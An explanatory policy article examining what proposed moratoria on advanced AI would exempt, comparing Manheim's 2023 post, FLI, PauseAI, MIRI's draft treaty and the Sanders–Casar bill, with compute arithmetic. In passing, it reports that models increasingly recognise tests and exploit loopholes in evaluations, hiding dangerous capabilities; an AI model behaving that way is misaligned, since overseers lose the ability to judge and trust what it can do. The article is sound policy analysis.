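# What a moratorium on advanced AI would leave alone: existing systems, academic research and safety research

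## What a moratorium would stop, and the three things it is said to leave alone

A moratorium on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) halts a specified class of AI development until stated conditions are met. People tend to use "pause" for a short or voluntary halt and "ban" for a legal prohibition of any length. Proponents of a moratorium fear that AI systems far more capable than today's could cause catastrophic harm, up to human extinction, and that nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe.

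The proposals usually come with an assurance that people could keep using existing AI systems, academics could keep studying current models, and safety research could continue as long as it does not build something dangerous. Each of these is an exclusion, an activity that the moratorium does not restrict, whether or not its text mentions it. A carve-out gives firmer protection because it is an express exception for something the general rule would otherwise prohibit. An activity that the text does not mention stays lawful only as long as the rule's definitions do not cover it.

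The "moratorium" that the US Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025 would have paused state regulation of AI, not AI development. It would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws, for ten years in its first version (Lima-Strong, 2025, *It's Back. Congress Gears Up for Year-End Fight Over Moratorium*).

### How developers make and use a model

A model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that determine its output for a given input. Training is computation that changes those numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides the process into stages. Most arguments about a moratorium's scope depend on which stage an activity belongs to.

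In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a rough "base model" with broad knowledge, which post-training then refines. One post-training method is supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen dataset, such as a large collection of radiological images. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Inference is the ordinary running of the trained model, such as when someone asks a chatbot to plan a trip, and it does not change the model's parameters.

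A model is also only one part of a system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, such as GPT-5, with a chat interface, filters and web access. Developers can also add "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan, remember and use tools, which can make a system much more useful without changing the model's parameters. So a promise to leave "current systems" alone might protect only the product as it stood on a certain day, or also whatever a company later builds around the same model.

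The exclusion for existing systems has a different effect on closed and open-weight models. Developers of closed models keep the parameters on their own machines and sell access. A government could order them to switch a model off, so leaving it running is a real choice. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. Nobody can recall such a model once it is released, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out, and its safeguards are easier to remove. Excluding open-weight models from a moratorium is therefore mostly an acknowledgement that they can't be withdrawn.

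Existing models can also help produce new ones. In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", and some researchers have obtained highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. The method needs an existing teacher, so it cannot directly improve on the best models, but it spreads their abilities to other models cheaply.

For most of the past decade, advances in AI came from larger training runs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used, as "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer. A halt on larger pre-training runs would now leave two working ways to improve AI, both of which start from existing models.

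### Measuring a training run

Proposals that need a measure of scale commonly use training computation, which one counts in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. The standard estimate goes back to Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) splits the 6 into two components. Running a token forward through the model takes about 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, takes about 4, because it computes two sets of derivatives and each takes about as many operations as the forward pass.

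Take a model with 70 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

These numbers are realistic. Meta's Llama 3 family includes a model with 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, according to *AdditiveLLM* (2025), a study that fine-tuned a small Llama model to predict 3D printing defects. The table compares the example with four real models. The figures for GPT-3 (OpenAI) and Chinchilla (DeepMind) come from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), and those for two recent open-weight models, Qwen3-1.7B and Trinity Large, come from *ÜberWeb* (2026).

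| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training computation (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 5.63 × 10²³ |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion active, 400 billion in total | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Worked example | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

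Chinchilla has as many parameters as the worked example but was trained on about an eleventh of the data, and so took about an eleventh of the computation. Qwen3-1.7B has roughly a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but took more computation to train. "Large" is therefore ambiguous, and a rule about large models has to specify which quantity it means. Trinity Large is also hard to classify because it is a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only some of its parameters for each token. *ÜberWeb* counts only the parameters used for each token. Counting all 400 billion would give a figure about thirty times higher.

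The formula also gives a slightly low total. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another because they typically made up less than 10% of the total for the models it covered. That share grows when models process very long texts.

Inference needs only the forward pass, which takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. The 70-billion-parameter model could therefore produce about 45 trillion tokens before inference used as much computation as training did. That is 45 billion answers of 1,000 tokens each, or about 45 for each of the almost one billion people who now use general-purpose AI. A popular system may well produce more than that, and a rule that counts only training computation would not include any of the computation used for inference.

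The computation used in post-training is harder to count. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies the same factor of 6 to supervised fine-tuning but splits reinforcement learning into three steps. The model generates text, a reference copy of the model evaluates it, and the developer updates the parameters. The first two steps are forward passes and the third is training proper, and together they take about 10 operations per parameter for each generated token. Much of the computation in reinforcement learning is therefore physically the same as inference, so a regulator who looks only at what the chips are doing could have trouble telling reinforcement learning from inference.

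Regulators have already had to decide which computation to count. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how companies should add up training computation under the EU's AI Act. For models that might count as posing systemic risk, providers should generally include all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. For example, a company that generates 100 samples of private synthetic data and trains on the best 10 must count the computation used to generate all 100. It need not count "purely diagnostic" work, such as evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), or computation that improves a model only through what the staff learned from it.

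That is close to the distinction the exclusion for safety research needs, between work that makes a model more capable and work that finds out what it can do. But the guidelines cover what a provider must count and don't prohibit anything. A moratorium may not be able to ignore what people learn from an experiment, as an accounting rule can, because those lessons are how the next model gets better.

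### The claim in *What's in a Pause?*

David Manheim, a policy researcher, states the exclusions compactly in *What's in a Pause?*, which he published on 16 September 2023 as part of AI Pause Debate Week, a series of posts on the Effective Altruism Forum. He began by complaining that agreeing or disagreeing with a policy means little while the policy has no details, and he asked what a moratorium would include.

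He thought there was "at least widespread agreement" on several things that it would not. "Current systems aren't going to be withdrawn," he wrote, because any ban would aim at systems more dangerous than those in existence. Nobody was proposing to forbid academics to work with the models of the day. Safety research aimed at later systems would go on as well, provided that it did not itself "involve building dangerous systems". Rob Bensinger disputed the extent of the agreement the same month, in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*

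Manheim added a fourth exception, which people quote less often, for systems that "reasonably demonstrate that they are low risk", though he admitted it was unclear how anyone would show this. Unlike the others, this exception would allow new systems. It puts the burden of proof on the developer, and without an agreed test it could let through almost everything or almost nothing. Testing has not become easier since. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that models now more commonly distinguish a test from real use and find loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

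Existing systems would escape the ban but still face oversight. Manheim wanted countries to monitor the development and deployment of at least all systems larger than GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to make developers register their training data, methods and expected capabilities in advance. He also wanted governments to enforce existing law against harmful uses. He left open several questions about existing systems, including whether to allow arbitrary plugins and whether to ban the open release of models.

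Manheim's assurance about "current" systems fits those that existed in September 2023. It does not obviously extend to every system that exists on the day a moratorium starts, though many people would now read it that way. He called on every country to immediately pass laws that would, from 2025, ban the training or deployment of any system larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, unless an international body had reviewed it. Under that wording, a larger system that a company finished in 2024 would still need approval before anyone could deploy it, even though it already existed when the ban began.

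He wrote that there was no concrete proposal for a pause, temporary or permanent, that he could support, because the proposals lacked clear criteria, the backing of the necessary actors and a workable means of monitoring. He considered a six-month voluntary pause a distraction and a halt by one company or country not credible. He thought a negotiated multilateral agreement centred on countries and international corporations was worth discussing. Under such an agreement, the halt on each dangerous type of development would have no fixed end, and safety experts would help decide when to relax it. The exclusions are his forecast of what the agreement would contain, and negotiators could decide otherwise.

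### Why support means little without scope

Manheim was writing in a debate whose participants all thought AI was dangerous but could not agree on what "pause" meant, according to Scott Alexander's account of that week, *Pause For Thought* (2023). Thousands of people had signed an open letter earlier that year asking for a six-month halt, but the debate's organisers could find nobody to argue for it. Alexander describes the letter as a compromise signed by people with quite different positions. Some wanted to stop just before AI became dangerous, some wanted to stop until a regulator was in place, and some wanted to stop altogether.

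Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, predicted that safety researchers would need government approval in case their work also made AI more capable, and that this would slow them substantially. Manheim had listed safety research among the things that no ban would stop. They were in effect judging different policies, and Manheim later concluded that many opponents were against something other than what supporters had in mind.

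Comments on Manheim's post showed a narrower confusion about which systems a moratorium would cover. The post had cited a program that could design toxic chemicals as an example of present harm. A reader posting as tommcgrath objected that this was a special-purpose model, which a pause on large language models would probably not affect. Another reader, Zach Stein-Perlman, said that when his friends spoke of a government-enforced pause, they mostly meant a limit on the computation used to train language models. If "moratorium" means that, a great deal of AI falls outside it without an explicit exemption.

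What a moratorium leaves alone can also weaken it. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* asks whether a moratorium would cover only the training of large systems or also related technologies, some of which might make powerful AI possible with smaller systems or less training. Suppose researchers working lawfully on small models find a method that needs a tenth of the computation. The model in the worked example would then take 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP to train, and a limit between that figure and the old one would no longer prevent its training.

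## How widely the exclusions are accepted

Manheim wrote of "widespread agreement" but cited no survey or list of proposals. In a footnote about critics of a moratorium, he named Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman of OpenAI, the company Anthropic, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and even the AI researcher Yann LeCun as agreeing that nobody should build dangerous systems. This is agreement about what to prohibit, and someone can share it without having an opinion on whether academics should keep working with today's models.

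Scott Alexander, summing up the same debate in *Pause For Thought*, was more cautious. He found "at least some agreement" that governments would ban frontier models, such as those trained with more computation than GPT-4. Smaller models and novel uses would either be allowed or face a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration. The second option is quite different from the first, because the regulator could refuse to approve a use.

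*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a later review, comes closer to a survey. It compares treaty proposals made since 2023 and looks for areas of consensus and disagreement. In *New AI safety treaty paper out*, the reviewers recommend regulating development above a compute threshold, ideally in both the private and public sectors and for both civilian and military use. Small-scale work would be exempt because it falls below the threshold, but a public university that wanted to train a model above it would presumably get no exemption for being a university.

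### What the campaigns ask for

The exclusions are older than Manheim's post. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks to human survival, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that began the public argument. The letter asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It added that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general, and asked for research and development to turn to making existing state-of-the-art systems "more accurate, safe, interpretable, transparent, robust, aligned, trustworthy, and loyal".

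The signatories went further than Manheim, because they wanted companies to keep improving their existing systems. The first improvement on their list was accuracy, which is a capability. In the same letter, they asked companies not to train systems more powerful than GPT-4, but a company that spent six months making GPT-4 more accurate could well have ended up with one.

Nine days after the letter, FLI wrote in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the pause did not imply a ban on all AI research and development, or on the use of systems already on the market. It concerned only frontier training runs, which a very small number of developers could carry out. But FLI added that these answers did not necessarily reflect the views of the signatories. The letter's 31,810 signatories therefore endorsed its sentence about redirecting research, while the explicit assurance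 about existing products came only from FLI. The companies did not pause, as MIT Technology Review's *Six months on from the pause letter* (2023) recorded, so nobody had to work out when improving a system becomes training a stronger one.

FLI's next big statement, the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, is a single sentence, which FLI's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, gives in full. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do it safely and keep control of the result, and the public strongly supports it. By the time of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65*, over 50,000 people had signed, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from both left and right. The count on FLI's website has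 since passed 134,000.

That sentence mentions none of the exclusions. One can infer that existing systems would be exempt, as long as nobody regards them as superintelligent, and that safety research would continue, because scientists could hardly reach the consensus needed to lift the ban without it. Nothing in the wording gives similar support to academic research with current models. In its announcement, FLI wrote favorably of AI tools that could help solve pressing problems, but people signed only the sentence. Its brevity probably helped bring together people who would have argued over the details, but it also means that a signature, though good evidence of support for the prohibition, is poor evidence of what the signatory would exempt.

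Only one poll result bears on scope. A commenter on plex's post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a finding that 64% of respondents thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, and that only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. The finding distinguishes superhuman AI from other AI, but it doesn't show whether the same people would want to keep the chatbots they already use or let universities experiment on those chatbots.

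### PauseAI's "almost all"

PauseAI, a volunteer movement that wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI by treaty, has published far more than FLI on what a pause would cover. In its *FAQ*, the group says that "almost all currently existing AI would be legal under our proposal", and that most future models would be too. In a March 2026 account of its organisation, PauseAI (2026) says it is "not anti-technology" and wants to pause only the most powerful systems until binding international safety standards exist.

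PauseAI has changed where it draws the line, though. In an older version of its FAQ, it called for a ban on systems "more powerful than GPT-4". The newer wording refers to "more powerful general AI systems" without naming a model. A ban based on GPT-4 would cover many systems that companies have released since 2023. If the line is whatever exists at present, each new release becomes an existing system and raises the line.

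The word "almost" also has consequences, which become clear in the group's detailed proposals. PauseAI (2024) wanted an international agency to approve deployments as well as new training runs above a certain size, for which it gave 1 billion parameters as an example. Developers could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety, and a model counted as more powerful than GPT-4 if it met any one of these conditions:

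- it has more than 10¹² parameters;
- its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP;
- its developers expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

PauseAI (2025) used the list to define general AI models instead, and replaced the last condition with an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Both versions allow deployment only after testers have found no dangerous capabilities, and neither exempts models already on sale. Taken literally, the proposal could require a company to withdraw an existing system that failed the tests, a step Manheim had ruled out.

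The 1-billion-parameter example matters more for academics than the higher limits. The 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier needed 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below PauseAI's compute limit of 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developers could increase the training data from 15 trillion tokens to about 24 trillion before reaching that limit. But they would need the agency's approval to start, because the model is seventy times the size of the example. A university group would also need approval to train a model as small as Qwen3-1.7B. PauseAI offers no academic exception and doesn't specify whether fine-tuning an existing model counts as a new training run. If it does, much ordinary academic work with current models would need a permit.

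PauseAI also suggests that governments may have to restrict the publication of new training algorithms and of improvements to how models run, since some of these "could drastically change what can be done with existing models". Its example of a publication that changed the field is the Transformer, the model design behind nearly all recent progress. In 2024 and 2025 it compared the means of enforcement to those used against illegal pornography. PauseAI (2026) kept the idea in the April version of its proposal and gave biosecurity as a field where such limits have worked well. These measures are part of its long-term policy, not the treaty it wants now. They would still limit academic freedom, because an academic who found a much better way to run an existing model might not be allowed to share it.

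PauseAI's position on safety research is close to Manheim's. Its *Pausing AI Development Might Go Wrong. How to Mitigate the Risks?* addresses the objection that people learn to make AI safe by building it. It proposes a procedure for approving certain training runs, so that researchers could learn from bigger systems "if we can assure their safety". But researchers often want to study a bigger system because they cannot yet assure its safety. PauseAI accepts that this route might fail, and suggests that humanity could then try to augment its own intelligence with other technologies.

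### People outside the agreement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of a halt, wrote in *TIME* in 2023, about six months before Manheim's post, that the world should shut down its large computing clusters. Companies use such clusters both to train models and to run them for customers, so a literal shutdown would have taken many closed systems out of service. Open-weight models small enough to run on ordinary machines would have kept working.

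Yudkowsky's later position allows more exclusions. The website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Nate Soares, includes a draft treaty. Under *Article IV*, training runs below 10²² FLOP would need no oversight, and the treaty body could make carve-outs for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. Inspectors could monitor larger permitted runs, ask for copies of the model and order a halt if they saw worrying behaviour. The overview in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accepts some kinds of AI that stay far from superintelligence, but only under international supervision. It is hard to tell how much of the difference is a change of mind, because a treaty has to specify what happens to everything outside the shutdown, and a magazine article calling for one does not.

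The lower limit in that draft, 10²² FLOP, is close to PauseAI's limit of 1 billion parameters. By the standard formula, a model of that size reaches 10²² FLOP after about 1.7 trillion training tokens. The two campaigns have rather different reputations, but they would begin to supervise training at a similar scale, at least for small models. The match is rough, since one limit counts parameters and the other computation. Developers now train small models on far more than 1.7 trillion tokens, and training Qwen3-1.7B took 37 times as much computation as the draft's limit.

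The protest group Stop AI also dissents, directing its demands at existing general-purpose models too. Under Manheim's own post, a commenter argued that governments could stop frontier models just by enforcing existing laws on copyright, personal data, biometric data and images of child abuse. The commenter was referring to the datasets behind current models, and added that it was unethical to ignore the harms of open-source ones. On this view, a model is unlawful because of how it was built, regardless of its age or strength. PauseAI takes a similar but narrower position, proposing to ban training on copyrighted material. Manheim wrote later in the same post that there "are and certainly will be" AI models that should be banned. This is difficult to reconcile with an unqualified promise about current systems, unless the promise covers only the general-purpose models that most people have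 in mind.

Fewer people have directly opposed exempting academic research. The most extreme halt discussed in 2023 was a complete ban on progress towards human-level AI, under which governments would prevent new model designs, forecasts of how models improve with scale, and even the study of how existing models behave. It came up as one end of a range of options, and none of the campaigns above asks for it. However, it follows fairly naturally from the belief that any knowledge about AI brings dangerous AI closer.

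According to Manheim, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen differs from the other critics because he opposes any restriction on AI and would fight its misuse with more AI. He would leave all three activities alone, but it would be misleading to count him as part of an agreement about exclusions because he would leave everything else alone too. Some other opponents of a pause assumed the exclusions would apply but thought them worth little. They argued that safety research would suffer because a pause would limit researchers to GPT-4 and weaker models.

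The table shows the main positions. An exclusion is "stated" if the proponents explicitly promise it, "implied" if it follows from how they define the prohibition or the conditions for lifting it, and "absent" otherwise.

| Position | Existing systems | Academic research with current models | Safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manheim, 2023 | Stated | Stated | Stated, unless it builds dangerous systems |
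| Future of Life Institute, letter of 2023 | Implied | Implied | Stated, for existing systems |
| Future of Life Institute, FAQ of 2023 | Stated | Implied | Implied |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Implied | Absent | Implied |
| PauseAI, FAQ and proposals | Stated, for "almost all" | Absent, with possible limits on publication | Stated, subject to approval |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, *Article IV* | Implied, under supervision | Implied, for small training runs | Stated as a possible carve-out, for evaluations |

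Nobody in the table rejects an exclusion outright, whereas Yudkowsky's 2023 demand in effect did so for many existing systems. Only Manheim states all three exclusions. The "widespread agreement" he describes is best supported for existing systems and safety research, though the campaigns attach conditions to both. For academic research, it rests mostly on the fact that nobody wants to stop it, which would not help a university that had to show the government a permit.

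### Harmless, unenforceable or too popular to ban

People often support the same exclusion for different reasons. Some think the activity is harmless, some think a ban on it could not be enforced, and others think a ban would drive away the moratorium's supporters. These reasons can stop applying at different times, so it matters which one each person relies on.

Manheim and PauseAI defend leaving existing systems alone mainly by arguing that they are harmless, in the limited sense that they are not about to cause a catastrophe. Manheim wrote in 2023 that the AI of the day posed no immediate existential risk, though it was "doing significant damage already". He compared it to a fire in the basement that has not yet burned the people in the attic. PauseAI says that it does not regard current models as an existential threat, and that most of the next ones probably won't be either. The Future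 of Life Institute did not make even this limited claim. It wrote in its FAQ that AI systems of any capacity cause harms, from discrimination to weaponisation, and cited a drug-design model that researchers had repurposed to generate biochemical weapons.

Excluding existing systems because they are harmless is justified only while they remain harmless. PauseAI was answering a question about GPT-4, a model from 2023. Elsewhere, PauseAI lists manipulating humans, planning strategically and writing code as abilities that make a model worth restricting, and programmers use existing systems to write code every day. If a moratorium began a week after companies trained a system that could help cause a catastrophe, that system would count as an existing one. Someone who exempted existing systems because they were harmless would have no reason to exempt this one and, to be consistent, should want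 it withdrawn.

The infeasibility of a ban matters most for research. PauseAI supports pausing relevant algorithmic and runtime improvements, but concedes that this would be harder to enforce than limits on computation "because hardware is easier to trace than software". If such research continued under a PauseAI treaty, it would be because inspectors could not find it, so better monitoring would weaken the case for leaving it alone. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Soares is president, makes a related choice in its own draft agreement. According to MIRI's *Summary*, the drafters chose computing thresholds to prevent the training of superintelligence while leaving out most household and personal use. This spares governments from inspecting people's homes and avoids a great deal of opposition to the agreement.

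The need for support is clearest in the writing of organisers. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes describe the pause on advanced general-purpose AI as "simple and concrete enough to organise a movement around". They don't claim it is the ideal policy, and would back a better way of preventing catastrophe if one emerged. They also want to distance themselves from general hostility to AI, and PauseAI says most of its members consider themselves techno-optimists. A campaign would presumably lose many of these members if it tried to take away the tools they use. FLI's 2023 letter appealed to a similar sentiment by promising a long "AI summer" in which society would enjoy the benefits of existing systems.

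But da Rui and Fournes also argue that the more deeply AI companies' products are embedded in public infrastructure, the harder it becomes for a state to bind the companies. Continued use of existing systems keeps the public on the side of a moratorium, but it also strengthens the firms that the moratorium has to restrain. Organisers who exempt these systems to win support are betting that the first effect will outweigh the second, and I know of no evidence that settles whether it will.

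A supporter can also accept an exclusion in order to get any moratorium at all. *We're not ready* considers a US moratorium on training runs above the scale of the day's best models and calls it "probably a good thing", even if it did nothing to slow hardware production, more efficient algorithms or post-training. It does not suggest that these are harmless. PauseAI is warier and warns that some partial pauses could be worse than none, such as a national one that let less careful countries take the lead or an international one that nobody enforced.

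None of these reasons fits safety research very well. Proponents exempt it because they want more of it. FLI's signatories asked for robust public funding for it, and the 2025 statement makes the end of the prohibition depend on what scientists conclude. This is probably why few supporters of a moratorium oppose the exclusion. It also explains why Manheim and PauseAI add provisos, since a company that wanted to keep building could call its work safety research.

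## How draft treaties and bills draw the line

Unlike a campaign promise, a treaty or bill has to specify which safety research may continue, because an inspector or a judge will eventually have to decide whether a particular project is lawful. Drafters have four main ways to leave an activity alone. They can set a compute threshold that the activity stays under, write a definition of what is prohibited that excludes the activity, list permitted purposes, or let an authority issue permits. Most texts combine these methods, and every method allows some projects it should prohibit and prohibits some it should allow.

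### Thresholds, definitions, purposes and permits

A compute threshold is the easiest line to apply in advance. Developers choose the number of parameters and the amount of data before they start, so they can work out whether a training run would be lawful, and an inspector can check their arithmetic. But compute is only a proxy for what the finished model can do, which is what people worry about. A threshold lets through a dangerous model trained with little compute, either by a more efficient method or by distilling a stronger model. It also catches large models that pose little danger. A weather service training a very large forecasting model would need the same permission as a company training a general-purpose chatbot.

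A law can ban the dangerous kind of system directly. If it bans only "superintelligence", hospital software that reads X-rays falls outside the ban, and the drafters don't have to mention hospitals. But developers can't test whether a model meets the definition until it exists, so they may find out only after training that they have broken the law. A narrow definition also permits a model just short of superintelligence, even if that model could do most of the work of building the next one, while a loose definition covers ordinary products.

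A single word can change which systems a bill covers. ETO AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an online copy of an earlier US Senate bill, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has "all of the characteristics" on a list, or that someone could easily modify to have them. The list includes long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance, according to Congress Docket, a site that summarises bills. A system that outperformed people at every written task but couldn't work alone for long would fall outside this definition. The definition would cover that system if "any" replaced "all".

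The same bill also has a compute threshold. It counts an AI system as "advanced" if its developers used more than 10²⁶ operations to train it. The Secretary of Energy can propose a different definition by rule, subject to Congress's approval, presumably because the drafters expected the number to go out of date.

A list of permitted purposes suits drafters who know what they want to exempt, but a developer's purpose doesn't limit what a model can do. A company could train a broadly capable model for doctors, and the model might write software as readily as it summarised patient notes. The list would also prohibit useful work the drafters hadn't thought of, such as a model for diagnosing crop diseases if they had listed only human medicine.

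Under a permit system, officials decide when someone applies, so they can consider details that no drafter could foresee. They will approve some dangerous projects by mistake, particularly if they rely on tests that a model can recognise as tests, and they will refuse or delay some harmless ones. Delay hurts small applicants most, since a large company can employ people to handle applications, while a doctoral student has only a few years to finish. If a law requires permits before there is an office to issue them, it bans all work that needs a permit until the office is set up.

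### The agreement drafted at MIRI

One of the most detailed drafts of an international halt relies on thresholds and backs them up with permits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition of states led by the United States and China. They work in MIRI's Technical Governance Team. They want to stop AI development before anyone builds systems that could automate AI research, while people keep access to the current applications that they consider safe. The rules for new training depend on its scale:

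- above 10²⁴ FLOP, the coalition would prohibit it;
- between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would need approval, and the authorities would monitor the run;
- below 10²² FLOP, developers would need no approval and nobody would monitor them.

The table applies these rules to the models discussed earlier and to two open-weight models that Scher and colleagues mention, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The agreement would not ban the real models in the table, which already exist, but a separate cap would limit their further training. The last column shows how the rules would apply to training another model on the same scale.

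| Model | Training computation (FLOP) | A new run of this size |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 3.7 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Chinchilla | 5.63 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Trinity Large | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| DeepSeek-R1 | about 4 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| gpt-oss-120B | about 5 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Worked example (70 billion parameters) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

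All of these training runs would be subject to oversight, even GPT-3's, which used about 31 times the computation that the agreement would leave unmonitored. The agreement would do more than hold AI at its current level, because a competitor without a model like gpt-oss-120B could not train an equivalent, though a company that already had one could keep running it.

Scher and colleagues chose low limits because, they argue, nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a particularly dangerous model, and setting the limits too high could do massive harm. They also expect the same amount of computation to produce more capable models by the time an agreement takes effect, because algorithms and data keep improving. A model as good as DeepSeek-R1 would fall below the prohibition threshold once researchers could train it with slightly less than a quarter of the computation used for DeepSeek-R1.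 It would still need approval, so the officials who issue permits would have to identify dangerous models that fell below the threshold.

The draft uses computation, even though it measures capability loosely, mainly because countries can check it. Neither the United States nor China would trust the other to stop without verification, and neither can see what a rival's unfinished model will be able to do. Chips are much easier to check. Frontier training needs thousands of them, they are expensive and specialised, and they come from a concentrated supply chain. Governments could find them through sales records, electricity use, inspections, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Progress in AI is driven by both computation and better algorithms. Algorithms are harder to count, so the draft restricts research separately.

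Inspectors would first establish whether chips were running existing models, which the moratorium would leave alone, or training new ones. Reinforcement learning would be hard to classify as either.

Under the agreement, owners of any cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to declare it. The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip that performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the number format commonly used for training. At half that speed, 16 of them would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks and 10²⁴ FLOP in about four years. A cluster just small enough to go undeclared could therefore carry out a run without the required approval, but it could not reach the prohibited scale in any useful time. This gap seems acceptable because the limit spares small laboratories and hobbyists from declaring their machines, and what they could do in secret is limited.

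Article IV(4) of the agreement lets a technical body authorise exceptions, including for safety evaluations, even for training above the prohibition threshold. Ordinary testing of a finished model is inference, which a rule about training doesn't cover, so the clause matters mostly to evaluators who need to train a model.

However, the clause allows the technical body to make exceptions but doesn't require it to. A safety researcher who needs a run above 10²⁴ FLOP would have no right to one when the agreement begins, and the body could refuse or take years to decide. Without the clause, though, governments would have to renegotiate the treaty whenever they wanted to allow a large medical model above the thresholds.

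Negotiators could change the limits before the agreement took effect, and the coalition could change them afterwards. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. Scher and colleagues favour requiring only a small number of parties to consent to changes, which would make it easier to tighten the rules as training becomes more efficient. As a result, a university that needs no permission under the original limits might need it a few years later for the same work.

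### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar built their US bill around a definition. They introduced it on 23 September 2026, as they stated in a release that day, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* gives the date as 3 September, probably because Sanders's Senate office had announced that he was "introducing legislation". But the text was still unreleased then, as Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted. The bill had no number yet when Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) appeared on the afternoon of 23 September.

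The Sanders bill was still in committee later in the autumn, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* had already given it little chance of passing a Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump opposed such limits. But some employees of the companies it would restrain supported it, including a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group and a software engineer at Google DeepMind.

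The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, defines this as a system that meets either of two tests. A system meets the first if its abilities "match or exceed" those of humans in cognitive work across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. It meets the second if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

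By 23 September the sponsors were using a narrower definition. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes it as AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity. A system that only matched humans would no longer qualify, and "most domains" is more demanding than "a broad range". The definition also no longer mentioned undermining the government, only overthrowing it. However, a court would apply the statute rather than a press release, and people can easily soften a definition by accident when they shorten it for the press.

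A ban on systems that "match" humans would prohibit artificial general intelligence (AGI) under the name of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define AGI as AI that performs at human level across all cognitive domains, and superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They expect AGI to arrive first. One reason to ban AGI too is that it might quickly build its successor, but someone who signed a statement against superintelligence has not necessarily agreed to that.

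Everyday use of the term doesn't help either. The day before the sponsors introduced their bill, Trump told the United Nations that US documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". If officials and journalists follow him, the term will cover all AI, including spam filters, and a ban's scope will depend even more on the definition in its text.

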